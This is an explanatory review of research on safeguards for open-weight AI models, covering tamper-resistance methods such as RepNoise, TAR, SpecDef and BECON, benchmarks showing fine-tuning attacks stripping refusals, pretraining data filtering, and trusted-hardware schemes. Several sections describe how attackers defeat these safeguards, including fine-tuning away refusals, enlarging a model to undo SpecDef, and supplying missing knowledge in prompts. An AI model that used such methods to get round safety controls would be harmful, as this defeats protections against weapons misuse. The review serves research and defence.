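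In the original tests, RepNoise seemed to work well. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. The unprotected model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to about 0.73 out of 1, while the protected model's never exceeded 0.13. RepNoise lowered general test scores by at most about two points, and the protected model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the unprotected one did. The scrambling had to reach deep into the network, because the protection disappeared when the researchers left the first ten layers unchanged.

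They also reported that more data and higher learning rates, which move the weights further at each training step, could defeat RepNoise. The defence also failed against a set of harmful questions that differed from those used to build it. This is a serious weakness because a developer won't know what data an attacker has.

IMMA, which Zheng and Yeh proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea to image generators. The developer simulates somebody adapting the model to make unwanted pictures, and searches for starting weights from which that adaptation works poorly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested IMMA on a version of Stable Diffusion that other training had taught not to produce nudity. Before fine-tuning, 32 of 205 test pictures contained nudity. After fine-tuning, an average of 119 did without IMMA and 62 with it. In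 a second test, fine-tuning a model that had lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh restored the style within ten passes through the training data, even with IMMA.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) checked the claims for TAR and RepNoise using the protected models that the original researchers published. A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to 26 attacks and to hundreds of steps.

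Qi and colleagues first reran the original attacks with the original software, five times each. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, which the software had always presented in the same order. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks meant to recover biosecurity knowledge. The original paper had reported that two failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to only about 45%. In the repeats, the most successful run of each attack passed 60%, not far below the original model's accuracy.

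The published results were within the range of the repeated runs, so nobody had misreported them. But an attacker can try five times and keep the best result, and a safeguard that holds in four runs out of five has failed against that attacker. The attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues used a standard training program instead of the original researchers' software.

Scores also depended on how researchers asked the questions. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity test, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and read the model's full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A second version fixed this but was overly cautious about harmless biology.

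Averages can hide failures of this kind. Twenty of the 28 attacks in TAR's original biosecurity tests were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and it largely broke the safeguard. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model with a score of 25% and two raise it to 70%. The average is about 28%, which looks like a success, but anyone who wants the knowledge back can use one of the two attacks that work.

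Neither method seems to have removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. TAR's model largely recovered its biosecurity score after training on harmless biology texts whose content the developers had wanted it to retain. The model couldn't have relearned the missing knowledge from texts that didn't contain it, so much of it must still have been in the weights.

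Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe safeguards the way testers describe safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which kinds of training its safeguards withstand, for how long and with what data, and others could check the claim.

### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

Researchers had tested their defences with different attacks and scoring methods, which made the results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Some attacks fine-tuned the models on harmful material, some used harmless material, and one changed the models' internal representations while they ran. An automatic search tried 40 combinations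 of settings for each pair of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 trials.

They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and more specific and convincing answers get higher scores. A model's score is the average over all its responses, so a model that scores 0.74 could have answered more than 74% of the requests, but less fully.

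The second measure was accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attack counted only if accuracy fell by no more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that began at 45% had to stay at or above 40.5%. This excludes attacks that make a model compliant but useless. When the search was run without this limit, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Accuracy on one test is an imperfect measure of ability, but when it fell by 10% or more, scores on four other tests usually did too.

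Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 in the worst case that stayed within the limit on lost ability. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of trials, where one with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

TAR did slightly better than the other defences. It lowered the worst-case score of Llama 3 8B by 0.12, to about 0.76, but cut the model's accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The 10% limit applied to this lower starting point, so the attack could count without restoring the lost ability.

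Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. On two of these models, four of the defences changed the average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' accuracy to between 7% and 9%, about the same as guessing, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain said that today's defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model will stay safe.

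These results fit an earlier review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

TamperBench mostly tests refusals, so it doesn't show how well defences stop a model from being taught knowledge it never had. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights to get past its refusals, because manipulating prompts or internal representations can take far fewer resources.

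### Making the model hard to train at all

TAR and RepNoise change what a model has learned, while SpecDef (Spectral Deformation) makes further training unstable without changing the model's answers. Rosati and colleagues wrote about it in a 2025 workshop paper and set out its theory, tests and limits in 2026.

It relies on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the error changes as a weight changes. Training moves each weight in steps toward lower error. If the error forms a wide valley, a fairly long step still reduces it. If the valley is narrow and steep, the same step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the other side.

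A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how to make the valley steeper without changing the output. It multiplies its input x by both weights:

y = b·a·x

With a = b = 1 and x = 1, the output is 1. If the developer changes a to 1,000 and b to 0.001, the output is still 1. But any change in b now has 1,000 times the effect on the output, because the model multiplies b by a.

Suppose somebody trains the model to output 2 and measures the error as ½(y − 2)². The slope of the error with respect to b is (y − 2)·a·x, and the curvature is a²x², so the rescaling raises the curvature from 1 to 1,000,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step in the first model moves b from 1 to 1.1, and the output rises to 1.1. In the second model, the same learning rate moves b from 0.001 to about 100, and the output jumps to about 100,000. A step reduces the error only if the learning rate is less than 2 divided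 by the curvature, so the rescaling lowers the limit from 2 to 0.000002.

In a model this small, a tiny learning rate would solve the problem, because b only has to rise to 0.002. A large model has billions of other weights, and the same learning rate usually applies to all of them. If the rate is small enough for the steepest direction, the other weights hardly change. Many language models stop learning when the rate falls below about one millionth.

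SpecDef does the same thing to entire layers. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, called a matrix, which stretches the input more in some directions than in others. The matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches the input. In most of the tests, Rosati and colleagues chose five layers at random and multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each by a large number, such as 10,000. They added a layer beside each one to cancel the extra stretching.

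The paper proves that the model's greatest curvature can't be much smaller than these singular values allow, provided that neighbouring layers line up well enough. It then uses a standard result about training. For the best method that relies only on slopes, working on a simple valley-shaped error, the number of steps that guarantees an error within ε of the minimum is

k ≥ √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

where L is the greatest curvature and d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. A millionfold increase in L therefore raises the guaranteed number of steps about a thousandfold.

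The developer doesn't have to train anything. Changing ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds. Even when the researchers multiplied the singular values by a billion, scores on standard tests changed by no more than about one point.

The next table shows how many fine-tuning steps Llama 3.1 8B needed to score above 60% on the biosecurity questions. The SpecDef model had first gone through unlearning, and its singular values were 10,000 times their original size.

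| Defence | Score before attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| RepNoise | 33% | only 47% after 510 steps | 30 steps | 33 steps |
| TAR | 29% | only 31% after 510 steps | 66 steps | 66 steps |
| SpecDef | 20% | model broke by step 10 | model broke by step 10 | model broke by step 10 |

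Attackers choose the learning rate, so they can avoid the lowest one, where TAR appears to succeed. At a learning rate of 0.00001, TAR added about 46 steps, while a model trained on filtered data was still below 60% after about 510 steps. Some of TAR's extra steps may just reflect its lower starting score.

A model "broke" when its perplexity at least doubled, meaning it had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defence because the attacker ends up with a poor model. Three training methods designed to cope with curvature also broke SpecDef models when the singular values were large enough. In the nudity test, a SpecDef version of Stable Diffusion produced no nudity in 205 pictures after fine-tuning.

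Increasing the singular values by too little can make harmful training faster. Without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B took about 293 steps at the lowest learning rate to pass 60% on a test of harmful answers. When the researchers multiplied the singular values by 1,000, the model reached 67% after about 33 steps on average, although at least one of the three runs damaged the model. They had to multiply the values by a million before every run damaged the model at every learning rate they tried.

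### What an informed attacker has to pay

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef isn't secure against an attacker who understands it. They also prove a more general limit, that an attacker can bring the inflated singular values back down by training a larger version of the model. If the largest singular value is M, a model about k times the size is enough to reduce it to M^(1/k).

For M = 1,000,000, doubling the model's size reduces the largest singular value to 1,000, tripling the size reduces it to 100, and a sixfold increase reduces it to 10. The resources the attacker needs grow in proportion to the model's size, but the developer's protection shrinks much faster. If the developer squares M, the attacker needs only about twice the resources.

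The researchers tested this on a model with 360 million weights. Without SpecDef, ten steps of fine-tuning made it answer most harmful requests. Applying SpecDef to every layer more than doubled the model's size. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about four times larger still, and undoing one of 10 million required a model about ten times larger. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which many gaming graphics cards can handle, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

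A tenfold increase would be a much bigger obstacle for a model with a trillion weights. It might deter hobbyists, but as Rosati and colleagues note, it wouldn't stop a government that wanted help with weapons. One well-funded attacker could also share the result with everyone else. The researchers consider cheaper attacks unlikely but don't prove that none exist.

The theorem covers methods that protect a model by increasing curvature, which slows training. Under standard assumptions about networks and their data, Rosati and colleagues show that a developer can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and the attacker can reverse those changes. They also consider two other ways to slow training. One is to trap the attacker's training in a dead end, but these are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The other is to move the weights far from any harmful solution,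 but a model that has learned a lot is usually already close to solutions for new tasks. They conclude that safeguards that rely only on slowing training can't offer real security.

The theorem doesn't cover safeguards that work in other ways, such as leaving facts out of the training data or encrypting the weights. Restoring a model's normal training speed wouldn't teach it the missing facts or decrypt its weights. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues recommend more work on hardware checks and encryption.

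### Slowing only harmful training

SpecDef blocks harmless as well as harmful training. In November, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduced BECON, which is meant to be more selective. It shapes the error on harmful examples and leaves the model free to learn other things.

Earlier work had tried to increase the condition number, κ (kappa), which is the greatest curvature divided by the smallest. A standard result is that, under ideal conditions, the squared distance to the best weights after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t of its original value. After 100 steps, this bound is about 37% for κ = 100 and 99% for κ = 10,000. But the bound only limits how slow training can be, so the attacker may still make much faster progress.

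Nguyen and colleagues argue that the slope matters too, because an attacker's short step of length ρ reduces the harmful error by about ρ times the slope. BECON therefore simulates one such step and trains the model so that the step barely reduces the error, which creates a plateau around the released weights. It also tries to increase κ for the harmful examples.

They compared BECON with the two older defences on Llama 2 7B. The table shows the share of answers that an automatic judge flagged as harmful after an attacker had trained the model on a harmful dataset for a given number of passes.

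| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 13% | 1% |
| 20 | 55% | 16% | 27% |
| 50 | 55% | 43% | 50% |
| 100 | 55% | 56% | 53% |

BECON gives the best protection against short attacks, but little difference remains between the three models after longer ones. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful training but doesn't prevent it, and suggest that current defences share the limit that Rosati and colleagues described. BECON also made the model somewhat less capable, with accuracy on one set of school science questions falling from 76.3% to 71.7%.

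BECON was more useful for protecting unlearning, at least against small attacks. An unlearned model answered 63% of the test questions correctly after an attacker trained it on 60 samples of the removed biosecurity material. With BECON, the model answered 36% correctly after the same attack.

### Protection against accidents

Rosati and colleagues still think slowing down training is useful for safety, where nobody is trying to cause harm, as opposed to security, which has to hold against an attacker. Their examples include users who weaken a model's refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, and developers who train a model with rewards and accidentally teach it unsafe ways to get them. Slowing down training could help in these cases because nobody would make a model several times larger by accident.

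Some tests support this view. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the data was harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and that of Llama 3 8B from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, every version they tried still reached at least 0.82. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data for a mathematics task, BECON reduced the share of harmful answers from 24% to 4%, and the model still learned the task.

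The evidence for RepNoise is mixed. Rosati and colleagues reported that it could limit the damage from harmless fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues largely undid its protection with 100 harmless examples. Those examples came from earlier research on harmless-looking data that weakens refusals, so a typical company's data might do less damage. Even so, a safeguard against accidents should withstand data that contains nothing harmful.

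SpecDef prevents accidental damage from fine-tuning by blocking fine-tuning itself, and the ability to fine-tune is one of the main reasons people choose open models. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will block only certain kinds of data. SpecDef models also stop working properly after ordinary quantization, because the stored numbers no longer have enough range and precision. Since quantized versions are widely used, many people with no interest in removing a safeguard would have a reason to look for a copy without SpecDef.

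## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data work better?

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data usually protects an open model better than training the model to refuse or forget it later. It doesn't work for every kind of danger, though, and an attacker with suitable data can still teach the model what was left out.

Refusal training and unlearning mostly hide knowledge that a model already has. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover and must teach it the subject almost from the beginning, which takes data as well as computing.

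O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological weapons, and then tried to teach the second group the missing material.

### Choosing what to remove

The main training data consisted of about 410 million web documents, too many for experts to read, so O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage automatic filter.

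The filter's first stage searches every document for 6,178 terms, which a language model compiled from 15,231 research papers on subjects related to biological threats. It flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. The search takes very little compute, and about 92% of the documents passed it without further checks.

On a set of labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms include "bioinformatics", which is common in ordinary biology writing. The second stage uses a small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to select which flagged documents to remove. Building this filter and running it on all the data took 0.83% of the computing needed to train one of the models.

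O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. For the main training data, both skipped the second stage and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. They differed in the last part of training, which uses a smaller selection of scientific and other high-quality text. There the strong filter again removed everything the list flagged, or 9.4% of the documents, while the weak filter used both stages and removed 5.0%.

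Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about five days on 128 high-end chips.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers tested the models on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that other researchers had used for TAR. They found that a model can do well on it without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three other models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone.

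O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped those 405 questions. They also made a harder version of the test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and never shows it the four options together. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
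| Biosecurity, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and filtering caused no clear loss of general ability. But the unfiltered model had little biosecurity knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the questions in the first row. Filtering would have to keep more knowledge out of a stronger model, which might also learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses.

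### Ten thousand steps or 126?

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 research papers about the missing subjects, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models substantially resisted this attack throughout. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over defences added after training.

Fine-tuning on harmless text gave even clearer evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. Training on Wikipedia articles left their biosecurity scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity when it reads harmful text. Harmless data alone had also brought back much of the unwanted behaviour or knowledge in models protected with RepNoise and TAR.

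In 2026, Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their tests of SpecDef, and the results look much worse. The model started at 40.8% on the biosecurity questions. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, but at 0.00003 it passed 60% after about 126 steps, which was still about twice as many as TAR's model needed at that higher rate.

The learning rate alone can't explain the gap between 126 steps and 10,000, because O'Brien and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002, which lies between the other two rates. The training material probably matters more. O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on research papers, while Rosati and colleagues trained it on 1,020 of the test's questions with their answers, then tested it on the remaining 255. At six questions per step, the model scored above 60% after seeing about 750 questions.

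Training on 750 multiple-choice questions is unlikely to have taught the filtered model a field missing from its training data. Yet it scored higher than the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which was trained on all the missing documents and scored only 52.8% on the full test. Much of the gain may have come from learning patterns in the test, especially since Rosati and colleagues kept the guessable questions. O'Brien and colleagues had found that general practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of filtered and unfiltered models alike by about two points, but their practice questions came from a different test and would not have taught the model the patterns in this one.

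The *Deep Ignorance* result supports a fairly narrow claim, that training a model of this size on the relevant papers doesn't quickly restore the missing knowledge. The re-test shows that 10,000 steps isn't a general measure of the filter's strength, because an attacker can choose other data and settings. Neither experiment measured whether the retrained model could help someone make a weapon.

### The price of teaching it back

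Even the longer attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 if each rented for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, although they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Collecting dangerous material might take more expertise, which few people have. But O'Brien and colleagues don't know how much work a useful dataset would require.

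The researchers also tried to make the missing knowledge harder to learn by teaching the models false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the research papers with deliberate errors, then mixed the results into the last part of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the biosecurity scores. One possible reason is that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

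### A model can look things up

Someone who wants help from a filtered model can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about unfamiliar text.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but every combination of defences the researchers tried failed when they both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstracts. Casper and colleagues still list this as an unsolved problem.

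How much this matters depends on what the user needs from the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find dangerous information with a search engine, a person can too, so the model may not add much. That argument is good when the user only wants a fact, but weaker when the user needs help judging which papers are relevant, combining them and working out why an experiment failed.

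Filtering might still help in those cases. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test would be valuable because people increasingly use models that can search the web.

### Facts, habits and hacking

Filtering training data has worked best for keeping specialised knowledge out of a model. It does much less to prevent tendencies such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests.

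O'Brien and colleagues examined two models with 1.7 billion weights from another research team, which had removed toxic and harmful text from one model's training data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers. They suggest that this is because a model can learn to insult somebody or agree to a request from a few examples, since neither takes rare knowledge, whereas explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts that appear in relatively few documents.

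If this is right, filtering can't replace refusal training. It also offers little protection against harms that depend more on a model's compliance than on its expertise, such as harassment. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for very narrow topics within them, perhaps because training data on the surrounding subject lets a model fill a small gap.

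Another reason hacking knowledge is difficult to filter out is that attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Removing everything useful for attacks would also remove much of what defenders need, and probably a good deal of ordinary programming knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

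Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a similar model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general ability about the same. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version, with access to a web browser, as good as possible at biology, and another as good as possible at hacking challenges.

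OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, without o3's usual refusals. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" risk, the level at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3. It did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that neither version had reached "High".

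These results helped OpenAI decide to release the model, but they don't show that its safeguards worked, since the researchers removed its refusals without much trouble. The danger was limited because the model wasn't capable enough, even after expensive training. Open models have become far more capable since then, so each new one needs its own test.

The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability. OpenAI had filtered harmful material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but it had not halved that text for o4-mini. After the researchers trained both models not to refuse, the models did about equally well on biology, which suggests that using less biology text made no substantial difference.

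Casper and colleagues cite this as a failure of filtering, but halving the amount of text on a subject is very different from removing nearly all of it. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of them can still learn most of the facts. The two models may also have differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same design. More encouragingly, Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may not gain much by simply training gpt-oss on more biology text.

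### Copying a model without its unwanted knowledge

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer who already has a finished model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to get a similar result after training. The developer first uses unlearning to suppress the unwanted knowledge, then trains a new model from random weights to imitate the first one's outputs. The new model learns the abilities that appear in those outputs, which don't include the suppressed knowledge.

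One of their experiments shows why the fresh start matters: two models can behave almost identically even though one can learn a skill much faster because it was trained on it before. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were practically the same. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

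The method also worked when the model being imitated had gone through ordinary unlearning, but it worked less well when the unlearning was poor. In tests with arithmetic, one unlearning method damaged skills the researchers wanted to keep and left more of the unwanted ones. The copy made from that model resisted retraining less than the other copies did, but still did better than unlearning alone.

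Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly before repairing it through imitation. They set the damaged weights to

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where θ_unlearned stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to replace. With α at 0, nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, nothing of the old model remains. More damage makes the unwanted knowledge harder to recover, but also makes the repair cost more.

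At its strongest setting, this method produced a model that resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to sort all of it. Even 60% of the cost of training a model with a trillion weights would be an enormous sum. But many developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models, and they could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost.

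The main experiments used models with only 100 million weights, and the retraining attacks lasted 500 steps. Lee and colleagues also found that the method made unlearning more durable on WMDP, but these tests are not enough to show that it would protect a large modern model.

### Larger models and stronger filters

Model size is the greatest uncertainty for filtering as well. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than today's leading open models, and the 2026 follow-up studies described here used even smaller language models.

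Filtering could become either harder or more effective as models grow. Casper and colleagues warn that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example, and that models can sometimes work out general knowledge from scattered hints. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. The largest had 1.8 billion weights, so the trend may not hold at the size of today's leading models.

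Better filters could also keep more of the useful text. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding the whole document loses harmless text too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied filters that work on individual tokens instead.

Some developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning the model on those genomes can restore some of the abilities its developers wanted to avoid. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that there was no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody could tell how much protection the filter had provided.

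In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering by making a subject harder to learn. They trained models on filtered data but regularly added steps that increased the models' error on medical text. To make a model of one billion weights predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. The trade-off between this protection and damage to other knowledge improved as models got larger. Medicine was only a test subject, and few people would want a public model that struggles to learn it. To be useful, the method would have to suppress a much narrower subject without making the rest of biology harder to learn.

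## Can hardware or encryption keep a model and its filter together?

Trusted hardware can keep a model and its filter together as long as nobody extracts the decrypted weights from the chip. Companies already use it to run secret models on customers' own machines. But the customer gets a sealed copy, which lacks much of what makes open models useful. Encryption can also protect a model without special chips, but running today's language models this way is far too slow.

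The aim is to let people run a model on their own computers without being able to separate it from its filter, watermark or licence. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, show why a simple check doesn't achieve this. Suppose the developer wraps a model M in a program that asks for a permit p with every input x:

output = M(x) if p is a valid permit for x, and nothing otherwise

Anyone who can read a program that combines a model with a filter can remove the filter and keep the model, just as users could skip Stable Diffusion's safety checker. To prevent this, the developer has to hide the model from the person running it or mix the filter into the model so thoroughly that nobody can remove it.

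### Giving the key only to approved software

The hardware route relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design with these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key service. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so it can sit on any computer.
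2. The user's machine starts a program in the protected area. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The chip signs an attestation, a statement that contains the hash and a temporary public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with that public key, but only the program in the protected area can read it.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with those of approved programs. If it finds a match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it.
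5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and returns only the answers.

The design is meant to protect weights from theft and users' data from snooping, but a developer could also use it to enforce a filter by making the filter part of the approved program. If a user removed the filter, the hash would change and the key service wouldn't send the key. This method would also work for a decoding-time watermark, because the routine that picks each word would also run inside the protected area.

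Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains how this works on recent NVIDIA chips. The main processor encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them in a region of memory that the operating system can't read.

The approved program doesn't have to be secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone involved audit its source code, and building it so that others can reproduce exactly the same file. The developer can then check that the program doesn't leak the weights, and the user can check that it doesn't leak prompts.

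### What companies use now

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that specialises in this kind of protected computing, published a specification for releasing keys. Its Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a signed file that identifies a model's weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. The key service sends each machine a single-use challenge that the chip must include in its attestation, so nobody can get a key by replaying an old attestation.

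Permission under WCM is also temporary. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the program must renew its authorisation regularly, and must stop and wipe the key if it can't. This would restore some of the control that a developer loses in an ordinary open release. If a filter proved faulty, the developer could approve a corrected program and let the old one's permission expire.

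WCM is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it uses synthetic attestations and a placeholder key, and its 91 checks don't include cryptographic verification of GPUs. Siddique ran a local example, which released the key to an approved program and refused it to a changed one. This confirms the rule's logic but doesn't test the hardware.

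Other companies already sell products based on the same kind of hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a system from Dell and SpaceXAI that protects a model's weights on customers' premises, and one from Deepgram and Fortanix that does the same for speech models. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, describes a service that instead hides customers' data from the AI company Cohere and from cloud providers. These products protect trade secrets and private data, so using them to keep a safety filter attached to a widely distributed model would be a new application.

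### An approved filter can still fail

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is secure or works well. Siddique points out that if an approved program has a function that exports the weights, attestation doesn't remove it. Similarly, a filter that misses half of all harmful requests will still miss them inside the protected area.

Users can still look for prompts that get past the filter, and the developer may not find out. In the design NVIDIA recommends, the model's provider doesn't see the inputs or outputs. This privacy is a large part of the appeal for a hospital or bank, but it means the developer can't notice a user trying hundreds of versions of the same harmful request, as the operator of a closed service could.

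The key service is another weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit its rules can effectively decrypt the model, even if the chips work perfectly. The service also has to stop approving old programs with known flaws, or an attacker could run one and use its flaw to reach the weights.

### Models that need a key in the chip

Another approach, model locking, builds the need for a key into the model's calculations. An early example is the hardware-protected neural network (HPNN), which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2020. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the result through a simple function. HPNN gives each protected neuron a secret bit k, which is 0 or 1, and changes its output to

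f((−1)^k · z)

where z is the weighted sum and f is the function. Suppose f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If z is 3 and the correct bit is 0, the neuron passes on 3. With the wrong bit, z becomes −3 and the neuron passes on 0.

The developer trains the model with a secret key, so its weights work properly only with that key. A chip or security module in the user's device stores the key and keeps it hidden. As *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) notes, the developer can then distribute the locked model openly.

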